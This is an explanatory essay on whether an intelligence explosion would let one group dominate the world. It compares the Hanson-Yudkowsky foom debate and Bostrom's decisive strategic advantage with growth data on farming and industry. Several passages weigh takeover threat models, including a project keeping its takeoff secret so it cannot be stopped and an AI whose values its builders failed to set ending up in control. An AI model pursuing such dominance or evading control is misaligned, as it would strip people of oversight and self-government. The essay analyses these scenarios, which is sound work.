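# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Would Let One Group Dominate the World, Compared with the Farming and Industrial Revolutions

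## What the claim says and what would have to be true

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further, and capability rises much faster than before. Some people who expect one also expect that the first team to start it would pull far enough ahead to control the world. Sceptics answer that farming and industry also transformed the world, yet no inventor or small group came to control it. By late 2026 the dispute has become practical, because the leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Governments and rival firms have to decide how seriously to take a small lead before anyone knows what it will lead to.

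### From an explosion to a single winner

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the passage, along with Good's proviso that the ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

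Good compared machines with people and did not discuss rival builders in his argument. His argument is as consistent with forty laboratories building ultraintelligent machines in the same year as with only one doing so.

The stronger claim is that the explosion would be local. In a local takeoff, or "foom", one project goes from weak to stronger than the rest of the world in a short time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this possibility in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky remarked there that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. One can accept Good's explosion and still doubt that one project would overtake the rest of the world. This was roughly the position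 of Hanson, who expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact.

### Hanson's three steps and Yudkowsky's correction

Hanson had asked for a clear statement of the argument and had not got one, so in a post titled "AI Go Foom" he wrote it out himself:

1. A machine can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware. People mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts, so machines have the advantage at self-improvement.
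2. A mind with no fixed capacity limit that concentrates on improving itself can keep going indefinitely. It improves slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Other things equal, its intelligence grows faster than a human brain's.
3. Whatever the starting handicap, the faster grower eventually wins. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

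The last step does not follow from the first two, which compare a machine with a human brain. To take over the world, a single computer must also outgrow the other computers, which can rewrite their code too. The summary gives no reason why one machine would grow faster than another.

Yudkowsky did not accept the summary as it stood. His own argument starts from optimization, by which he meant the power of a process to find rare good designs in a huge space of possible ones. Natural selection and engineers both do this, and in both cases, he held, the searcher barely changed while its designs accumulated. Science built on earlier science, but scientists had the same brains as the people who invented agriculture. He proposed fitting curves to that record, relating search effort to the quality of the resulting designs, and then applying the same curves to an AI that spends much of its effort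 on improving its own ability to search. He wrote that the result is flat if the AI falls below some threshold and "foom" if it lies above.

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with a wheelbarrow. If it is pushed at constant speed *v*, the distance covered is *x* = *vt*, which grows linearly. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that *dx/dt* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially, as *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*kt*), and its doubling time (the time it takes to double) is constant. Yudkowsky thought real self-improvement could be steeper still. In a later post he imagined chip researchers who themselves run on the chips they design, and wrote *dy/dt* = *e*^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*, though he did not expect it to get there. Such growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity gets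 larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The model supports an intelligence explosion, but because it describes a whole civilisation of such researchers, it leaves open whether one project would have the explosion to itself.

The correction changes what evidence would count. In Hanson's summary, any lasting advantage in growth rate is eventually enough for one group to dominate. Yudkowsky's version allows for a system that improves itself a little and then stalls, so such a failure would not refute it. Whether there is a single winner then depends on how far apart in time the projects cross the threshold. A project that crosses a year before its nearest rival has that year to improve rapidly while no rival can, but if ten projects cross within a week of each other, none has much time alone.

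Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued at length about whether a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. On 18 November 2008 Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance. He read Yudkowsky as giving it more than 10%, and Yudkowsky's printed reply did not dispute that figure. "Hand-coded" meant programmed directly, as opposed to copied from a human brain, the route Hanson thought would succeed first. Today's systems fit neither description well, since developers train them on data, so these odds don't carry over to them unchanged.

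Hanson and Yudkowsky also disputed the speed. Hanson understood the claim to mean growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had acquired molecular nanotechnology. He said his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, so showing that nobody will conquer the world in a week does not refute it.

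### What would count as winning

Most later writers use two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

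A decisive strategic advantage is an ability and a singleton is an outcome, so either can exist without the other. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. A singleton might come about by treaty, and Bostrom counted a democratic world republic as one possible kind. Evidence that the world is moving towards common institutions is therefore not evidence that one AI developer will rule it.

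The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that was enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A project that could wreck other countries but not survive their retaliation would lack a decisive strategic advantage, though it would be extremely dangerous.

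### Four links

For one group to end up in control, four things have to happen, and each could fail while the others hold.

For one group to dominate, a gap in capability has to open between it and its rivals. The usual measure is the lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Bostrom reasoned that if the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. At speeds in between, a modest lead can be enough to open the gap. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes while its rival is still three months short of that turning point. The lead stays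 at six months throughout, but six months of progress adds more capability later in the takeoff.

The leader also has to pull ahead faster than others can copy it. Diffusion, the spread of a technique by trade, copying, migration, publication or theft, helps followers catch up. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor outruns the rest. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap. Trade among the competitors also narrows it, because when firms need inputs from each other, a winner's gains also benefit the rivals that supply it. Designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, one of the factors he watched most closely. Their dispute came to centre on how far AI design depends on a few big insights. A larger lead gives followers more to copy,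 but Bostrom warned that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to understand the leader's advances or to run them on older equipment.

Then the leader has to turn capability into physical and political power. Hanson illustrated a takeover with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its tools in private until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Such a firm would be very rich, but it would still be subject to a government with police and an army. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) hosted an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One starting point in the comments was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output (10,000 times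 a billion dollars is ten trillion), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project need not out-produce everybody if it can overpower the armies that matter, or steal. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the productive firm's assets by force. He allowed one exception, in which the value of resources changes abruptly and unexpectedly, and a company that held 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

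Finally, the claim requires that nobody stop the leading project. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to a takeoff, and he thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. He also thought governments might fail to notice in time. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The slower version of the claim is easier to believe as a forecast about technology, but it requires much more secrecy or much more passivity from everyone else.

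If each link had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. These numbers are only illustrative, and the links are not independent, since a huge gap makes copying harder and resistance weaker. But the arithmetic shows why evidence for a large lead cannot by itself establish control. Such evidence supports the first two links, and control also requires the other two.

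### Who the first mover might be

A first mover is whoever enters a new way of growing before others, whether a small team, a company, a state or a bloc of allied states. A small team starts with almost nothing except its idea, so it would have to grow enormously, as in Christiano's example. A company has money and staff, but it operates under laws that let a state tax it, break it up or take it over. A state already has territory and an army. If it produced a fifth of world output, it would need to grow only fourfold to match everyone else combined, if the others stood still. In the reading group, KatjaGrace similarly said that the United States might plausibly have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but a small group could hardly have done so. A bloc of allied states starts larger still, though its members must first agree on who controls the result.

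Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to another. For example, an industrial power that conquered its neighbours is a precedent for states but weak evidence about what a start-up could do.

The people who build the system may also not be the ones who control it. Bostrom noted that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but that the scientists and engineers who made the bomb worked under the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to an electorate of about one-tenth of the world's adults. The AI itself might also end up in control, which could leave the laboratory that built it with no more say over the future than its competitors. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, this happens because the builders do not understand their system well enough to set its values.

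### Why farming and industry are the usual comparison

On Hanson's account, the world has entered a new growth mode twice since humans appeared, first with farming and then with industry. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy, or in earlier times the population, doubles at a roughly steady pace. An intelligence explosion would presumably begin another. Forecasting it from earlier cases is called taking the outside view. Yudkowsky preferred the inside view, which works from the causes operating in the present case. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change in which many people improve many technologies, as happened with gears, steam engines and railways, without any single moment at which industrialisation occurred.

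Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what happened in the earlier cases. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson about previous successful takeovers of the world, he excluded farming and industry. He complained that farming "sets too low a standard" and that the first replicating molecule and the human brain were better comparisons. It is fair to worry that each side can pick the precedent that suits it, a habit that Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis", but Hanson gave a reason for his choice that others can check. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival form, whereas the success of competitors varied much less when farming and industry arrived, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. If he is right, the earlier transitions are a good guide to AI only to the extent that AI techniques also leak.

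## The pattern across past growth transitions

Taking an outside view, Hanson extrapolates from two million years of estimated world output to forecast that a new growth mode could double the economy every few weeks. He also claims that groups that entered a new mode early gained less with each transition, so a small project should not expect to take over the world at the next one. The forecast and the claim rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept either without the other.

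### The growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started with a history of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated from population figures. De Long's method works because people lived near subsistence for most of history, so extra output led to population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which put the population at about ten thousand roughly two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points, and he looked for a few exponential curves that would reproduce them.

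He combined the curves in two ways. One was a plain sum, in which the old and new economies grow side by side without affecting each other. The other was a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old and new modes, and *a* sets how abrupt the switch between them is, from extremely gradual when *a* is near zero to almost instant when it is very large. When *a* = 1, the formula is a plain sum. Hanson's best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the sharp transition to farming and *a* = 0.094 for the slow transition to industry. He suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

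| Growth mode | Doubling time, CES fit | Doubling time, plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foragers | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The brain figure comes from fossils, and Hanson included it only as a reference because brain size is not a kind of output. The forager figure can be checked against his *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), where he estimated that the foraging population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. That is a 400-fold rise, or 8.6 doublings of about 230,000 years each.

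The industrial figure depends much more on the model. The world economy was doubling roughly every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. The 6.3 years is the CES fit's doubling time for industry once it has fully taken over, a pace nobody has yet observed for the world as a whole. In the CES formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weights are equal in the year when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's, which the fit puts at 2020. Averaging 11% a year for industry with almost nothing for farming gives about 5.5% growth in that year, a doubling time of twelve and a half years. An economy that doubles about every fifteen years therefore neither refutes nor confirms the 6.3-year figure.

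### From past speed-ups to a forecast

In the CES fit, output doubled about 150 times as fast under foraging as brain size had before it, about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio and got possible doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

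The precision comes from the choice of model. The plain sum, treated the same way, gives a range of 0.05 years (under three weeks) to 4 years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an early message announcing the work, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of another version of his paper gives a figure in days, and in *AI Risk Again* (2023), he said every few months or faster.

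In the best-known version, published in IEEE Spectrum, growth speeds up 60- to 250-fold and the economy then doubles in a week to a month. The 60 comes from dividing 900 years by 15, and the 250 from the step between foragers and farmers. But dividing today's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Getting about a week requires starting from the 6.3-year figure. This discrepancy barely changes the general picture, since three months would still be astonishing, but it matters when someone treats "a month" as a measured quantity.

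Hanson counted about nine doublings of the economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. He expected that within three years of a noticeable break from the usual fluctuations, the economy would be doubling annually, and that two years later it might have grown a million-fold.

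Hanson tested the curves against the past. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the plain sum forecasts that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. It grew 37-fold. The CES version forecasts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it puts the industrial takeover at about 2060. Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. This is a good result for the plain sum, but industry was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether the method can predict a new growth mode. That would require data from before the mode began, such as data up to 1600 for industry.

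### Why early entrants may have gained less

In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson compared how far the descendants of early entrants spread after each transition. The first multicellular organisms were probably a tiny lineage, but their descendants soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. The first humans displaced almost all their near relatives. Early farmers, by his estimate, supplied 20–50% of the later population in the places they entered, and starting the industrial revolution increased Western Europeans' share of humanity by a factor of less than 2.5.

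The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he offered three reasons for the decline.

The number of generations in each doubling time has fallen. Suppose an early entrant keeps its advantage for half a doubling time before others find something similar, and a human generation is 25 years. Foragers then have about 4,500 generations to spread, farmers 18, and industrialists less than one. A lineage that raises 0.1% more surviving children per generation would grow about 90-fold relative to its neighbours over the foragers' 4,500 generations, but by less than 2% over the farmers' 18.

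Information also moves between groups more easily than it used to. Groups that can learn an insight from their neighbours survive and use it, whereas an insight that lineages cannot share can spread only if its holders displace everyone else.

The last reason is that groups have come to depend on each other over wider areas, and a group is harder to displace when its rivals need its goods. Hanson thought the industrial revolution was really Western Europe's rather than Britain's, so Britain gained little on its immediate neighbours while the region as a whole gained more on outsiders.

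From this he expected only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

Hanson admitted that the argument from generations is sensitive to how long a generation is. This is a serious weakness when the argument is applied to AI, because software does not take 25 years to reproduce. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that one could train a few machine minds intensively and then copy the best of them cheaply. If each copy counts as a generation, a month could contain a great many generations, and the trend would reverse.

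He considered the trends towards shared information and interdependence more robust. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* objected that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret because others could work out how they were done, whereas a developer who keeps AI code on its own servers gives rivals little to examine. We cannot settle this objection from the history of farming, because it concerns whether the trend will continue.

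Counting descendants is also a flawed way to measure this inequality. Another reader, commenting on *History of Transition Inequality*, pointed out that people worry about unequal power, which is different from reproductive success. Hanson granted that Western Europe gained more in GDP than in descendants. In the farming era richer groups grew larger, but in the industrial era rich countries had fewer children. Counting descendants will therefore make industry's early entrants look weak even if they gained a great deal of wealth and territory. This may explain some of the apparent decline in inequality from farming to industry. The earlier drop, from near-total displacement by the first humans to partial displacement by farmers, is more convincing because population was a fair measure of success in both cases.

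### Winning regions and flexible law

Outcomes can still be unequal when early entrants gain less. In a later post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson wrote that large inequalities between places would probably accompany the next growth mode too, and asked which places would benefit. The first mover in that post is a region or a legal jurisdiction.

He thought that inventing the technology helps, but less than technologists assume. It matters more to have the inputs the new mode needs and customers for what it produces, which favours economies that are already prosperous and well balanced. Legal flexibility may matter most. He expected the transition to take about five years, and a new mode that remakes the economy that quickly will soon conflict with existing laws. A place that needs years of consultation before it changes anything will not be where the mode first grows large. Places where new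 ventures can simply proceed would do better, as would places where a few decision-makers can change the rules quickly and commit to the change. He left open which places those would be.

Under this forecast about wealth, the location of the winning laboratory matters less. A company might invent the system in one country while the economy built on it grows in another. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson allowed that a nation leading in software copies of human brains might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he did not think the leading project itself would.

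The argument from law is also in tension with his argument from generations, where he assumed that an early entrant's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time and so shrinks as growth speeds up. Legislatures do not speed up with growth. If some delays stay the same length while the economy doubles ever faster, a delay that was once harmless can decide the outcome.

### A lead measured in doublings

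Suppose one group enters a new growth mode early and other economies don't grow until they enter it too. If the group's lead lasts for a time *L* and its economy doubles every *T*, its economy grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) before anyone else follows. This factor depends only on *L*/*T*, the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

A lead of one doubling time is 900 years for farming, 15 years for industry and one month in the slower version of Hanson's projected growth mode. In each case, the leader doubles in size during that lead. If followers always take about one doubling time to catch up, because a faster economy also copies faster, then moving to a faster mode gives the leader no extra advantage.

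The result is very different if the lead is a fixed number of calendar months.

| Growth mode | Time for one doubling | Growth during a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 900 years | 0.04% |
| Industry | 15 years | 2.3% |
| Projected, slower | one month | 64-fold |
| Projected, faster | one week | 67 million-fold |

A six-month lead was negligible in both earlier transitions, but it could be decisive for a large state whose economy doubles every month. A state that starts with a fifth of world output would match everyone else combined after two months and then overtake them. A company that starts with one ten-thousandth could profit greatly from the same lead, but it would have only 0.64% of world output after six months and would need a little over thirteen months to match the rest of the world.

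The table gives an upper limit. It assumes that a small group can run the new mode alone, but Hanson noted that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down, because the size of the whole economy limits them. A project doubling every month would need chips, power and buildings from suppliers that grow more slowly. The table also assumes that the lead begins when fast growth does. In the debate, Hanson found it hard to see how the first successful project in his brain-copying scenario could be much more than a year ahead. Twelve monthly doublings would be a 4,096-fold gain, but he expected the first copies to cost too much to be useful, so the project would spend some of that year making them cheaper before fast growth began.

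The right assumption for AI depends on what slows the followers down. If they only need to steal a file or read a paper, the delay may shrink to days. If they have to build data centres and power stations or wait for legislation, it may stay at months or years. The growth record cannot show which assumption is right, because delays of a few months left no trace in it when economies took 15 years or more to double.

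### How far three speed-ups can carry a forecast

Three speed-ups is a very small sample, and one of them compares growth in the size of the largest brain with growth in the number of people. Even if Hanson is right that every speed-up comes from the same distribution, a fourth draw has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three, because it is as likely as any of the others to be the largest or the smallest of the four. His range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore had only an even chance of containing the answer on his own assumptions. When Yudkowsky asked him about it, Hanson put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

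*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) questions what rule permits the extrapolation. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To judge whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth, one would study explosions. The fact that past economic transitions took more than a few minutes would not be reassuring, but one would have to think about causes to know that the economic trend was irrelevant. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair reply about growth rates, since any forecast has to start from something. It helps less with whether there would be a single winner, where the main dispute is about causes.

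It is not settled that there were separate growth modes, since history can also be read as one accelerating curve. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes the feedback behind this curve, in which a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double again sooner. According to Open Philanthropy, the economist Michael Kremer applied a version of this idea in 1993 to population figures going back a million years.

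Hanson had tried a simple accelerating curve. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own fits. But each of his fits had eight adjustable numbers, a lot for 54 data points, while a simple accelerating curve has two or three. Roodman (2026) added random shocks to the single curve, so that a slow century can be due to chance and doesn't refute the model. Most observations of world output then fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth would do so if the model were perfectly calibrated, so output has stayed closer to the middle of the predictions than the model's randomness implies. The median date at which output explodes is 2047. Roodman contrasted this with the more ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up.

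In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky judged steady acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. He thought Hanson's account of separate growth modes pointed to a similar explosion this century, though he saw no strong reason for the modes' timing or speed to follow a pattern.

The two readings have different implications for a would-be first mover. If there are distinct growth modes, some group has to enter the next one first, which opens a gap between it and the rest. If there is one curve driven by the world's total stock of people and ideas, there is no obvious threshold for one group to cross first, and growth accelerates for everyone who shares the ideas. But doubling times shrink on this reading too, so a delay of the same length still puts a group further behind as growth speeds up. Both readings also describe only the world total, which doesn't show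 how output is divided. The same monthly doubling could come from ten thousand firms growing together or from one firm that has absorbed the others.

### The displacement of other hominins

The transition to humans is the most worrying precedent for one group dominating the world. Our ancestors once shared the world with other hominins, including Neanderthals, and one lineage displaced the rest. Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* describes bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive, and waves of migration out of Africa in which later migrants almost completely displaced earlier ones.

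Hanson's explanation was that useful genetic information hardly crosses between species. Once the crucial brain changes arose in early humans, chimpanzees could not acquire them, and the changes could spread only as humans spread. But among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication.

This explanation fits chimpanzees well but fits Neanderthals less well, because they interbred with our ancestors and some of their genes survive in living people. Neanderthals disappeared even though some information crossed between the two groups. Leaks protect followers only if the important information leaks, and does so faster than the leader expands. A rival AI developer that can read the leader's published papers may still be unable to catch up if the leader's advantage lies in something unpublished.

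But the winners of this transition were scattered bands with no common decision-maker, and it took them many thousands of years. The human case is therefore a precedent for one kind of mind displacing another, though it gives little support to the idea that one group of the new kind will govern the rest.

### Replicators and brains, or farms and factories

Yudkowsky preferred the first replicator and the human brain as precedents because each began a new way of accumulating improvements. Before the first replicator, he argued, nothing in the universe accumulated them. A star that burned for longer did not pass on its characteristics to other stars. But when a molecule copies itself with occasional errors, better copiers become more common and their variants get tried in turn. Everything alive today descends from the first replicator, and there were no outsiders capable of trading improvements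 with it.

The brain was the next such change, because people with language can design in an afternoon what natural selection would need millions of years to produce. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes the human lead over chimpanzees to a cascade of improvements, each making others more likely, that never started in the chimpanzee line.

Yudkowsky conceded that farming was a watershed. He argued that it mattered because it multiplied the number of brains, perhaps a hundredfold, and produced surpluses that could feed specialists. The brains themselves stayed the same through farming and industry. An AI that redesigns itself would change the designer, and Yudkowsky distrusted any trend extended across such a change. He compared it to assuming that computer chips will keep improving at their historical pace after the engineers who design them start thinking a million times faster,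 even though that pace depended on engineers thinking at normal speed.

Yudkowsky compared two possible next innovations: a series of drugs that each add five IQ points, and a fully self-improving AI. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years with the drugs. Hanson's method seemed to predict a doubling time of a month in both cases, which Yudkowsky thought had to be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He was averaging over his uncertainty about which innovation would come next, not claiming that every innovation would produce the same growth rate. His reply is sound, but it implies that the estimate should change once we know the cause.

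Hanson defended his choice of precedents by arguing that similarity always depends on the purpose. A hammer resembles a mask if you want to decorate a wall, because colour and texture are then the deep features. For forecasting a sudden acceleration in the growth of a knowledge-driven system, he thought growth economics had the right concepts, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. In those terms, humans, farming and industry are alike. Yudkowsky's concept of optimization was his own and had not been tested in this way. Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

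Hanson proposed a test of whether changes to the brain matter much more than changes in technique. If they do, the arrival of humans should have produced a much larger jump in growth than farming or industry did, but his figures show three jumps of similar size. Yudkowsky denied that population growth measures the quality of design. A wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may replace the older wolves and leave a smaller population. The test is also weak because the first jump compares brain size with population and could have come out at almost any number.

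Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about growth rates, because the feedback I. J. Good described is absent from every case in Hanson's table. Hanson has the stronger argument about whether there would be a single winner. In both of Yudkowsky's precedents, the losers could not copy the winner. When Hanson asked what barriers would stop future innovations from spreading, Yudkowsky answered that a human could not install an improved cortical algorithm even if AIs were trading them, though he thought such trade unlikely. That is a reason to expect AIs to outpace humans, but it does not explain why one AI would outpace the others. Hanson responded by asking why an innovation found by one AI would not soon spread to other AIs.

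### Did the prior world grow together?

Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023. He accepted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but wrote that in those cases "large parts of the relevant prior world exploded together", and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. A lone AI venture would break this pattern only if it kept every other venture from using its key innovation for as long as the explosion lasted.

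A forum commenter replied that this seemed obviously wrong. Humans began as a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, and the other hominins are gone. Farming began among perhaps 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and only remnants of the hunter-gatherers survive. Industry began with a few million people in Britain and took over the world. On this account, each explosion started in a small part of the world, and Hanson's sentence is true only if "suddenly" and "exterminating" are read unusually strictly.

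The commenter is right that farming and industry each began with a minority of humanity. About four million people were alive when farming started, so its founders would have been between 2.5% and 25% of humanity, and Britain's share at the start of industry was smaller still. But all of these founding groups were far larger than a team in a basement, and farming and industry spread around the world mostly because other groups adopted them. Most people who farm or work in factories today do not belong to the group that started the practice, because their ancestors or governments, unlike the other hominins, took up the new methods in time.

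## What the first farmers gained

In this section, the first mover is the population of a region that lived by farming before its neighbours did. Hanson estimated that early farmers contributed 20–50% of the ancestry of later populations. Geneticists have since sequenced thousands of ancient genomes and found a much wider range, from almost nothing in parts of Asia and Africa to more than 70% across most of Europe.

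### Many starting points

People in at least eleven regions domesticated plants or animals independently, according to *Let's go fishing*. The oldest cereals that had visibly changed under cultivation are 11,000 to 12,000 years old. *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* dates the start of domestication in the Fertile Crescent of south-western Asia to nearly 11,000 years ago, and the oldest domesticated squash in the American tropics to about 10,000. Mexican farmers domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, as *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* reports. In northern China two kinds of millet were adapting to cultivation by 6,500 years ago, and rice followed in central China about 500 years later, according to *Unravelling domestication*.

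Farming in China began separately, with its own people as well as its own crops. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, found that the early millet farmers descended from people already living there. The evidence comes from only seven individuals, who lived between about 11,000 and 7,300 years ago (Chen, 2026, *Chinese scientists trace local origins of early millet farmers in northern China*).

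Farming began among many groups, not with one Mesopotamian population that then took over the world. Even within the Fertile Crescent, it emerged in several places among genetically distinct groups. South-west Asians had a lead of 2,000 years or more over the growers of Mexican maize, but this gave them no way to stop or even notice the development of farming in Mexico. Domestication also began in several regions around the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a change in shared conditions made farming feasible for many groups at roughly the same time.

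### One kilometre a year

Farming spread from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, across Europe at about one kilometre a year. Archaeologists estimate this speed using radiocarbon dating. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can date a charred grain or a bone by measuring how much of that carbon remains. They plot the earliest farming date at each site against the site's distance from a presumed origin and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the average speed.

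In 1971, Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza used the dates of 53 sites to estimate how fast farming spread across Europe. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the exercise with 735 sites in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005). They got 0.71 km a year by fitting distance to date and 1.04 km a year by fitting date to distance. Measuring routes around the Mediterranean instead of straight across it gave slightly higher speeds, and their overall range was 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-western Europe.

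They explained the speed with a "wave of advance", in which farmers at the edge of the settled area have many children, and the children settle a short distance away. The model gives a speed of

*v* = √(*am*/*T*) / (1 + *aT*/2)

Here *a* is the growth rate of a population with land to spare, *m* is the mean squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* is the length of a generation. The denominator lowers the predicted speed to account for children staying with their parents until they grow up. Anthropological records suggest that *a* is 2.9–3.5% a year, *m* is 900–2,200 square kilometres and *T* is 29–35 years. These values give a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, close to the observed range.

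Pinhasi and colleagues took this as support for migration, since nobody had derived the right speed from a model in which only ideas moved. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because a front could move at one kilometre a year with a good deal of copying or almost none. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the spread with different rates of learning and found that, within realistic limits, the rate hardly affected the speed.

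### Did the farmers move, or only farming?

Ancient DNA can help show how farming spread west, because Anatolian farmers and western European foragers were genetically very different. People in the new villages should have mostly Anatolian ancestry if farming families moved there, and mostly local ancestry if foragers learned farming from their neighbours.

LaPolice and colleagues compared the genomes of 618 Europeans from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, with simulations of how farming spread. In the genomes, farmer ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from Anatolia. The simulations matched this best when about one farmer in 1,000 at the advancing edge converted a forager to farming each year. Conversion at that rate accounts for about 0.5% of the speed of the spread. The estimate assumes that farmers and foragers never had children together. If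 they did, even less conversion is needed to explain the same genomes.

If foragers had learned farming at a rate only a few times higher, Europeans would have had much less farmer ancestry. In the simulations, learning rates above 0.3% a year left farmer ancestry below half across most of the landscape. The effect is large because foragers who took up farming at the frontier had farming children, who multiplied and spread as the frontier advanced. A little early copying can therefore determine whose descendants fill a continent, even when migration accounts for nearly all of the spread of farming.

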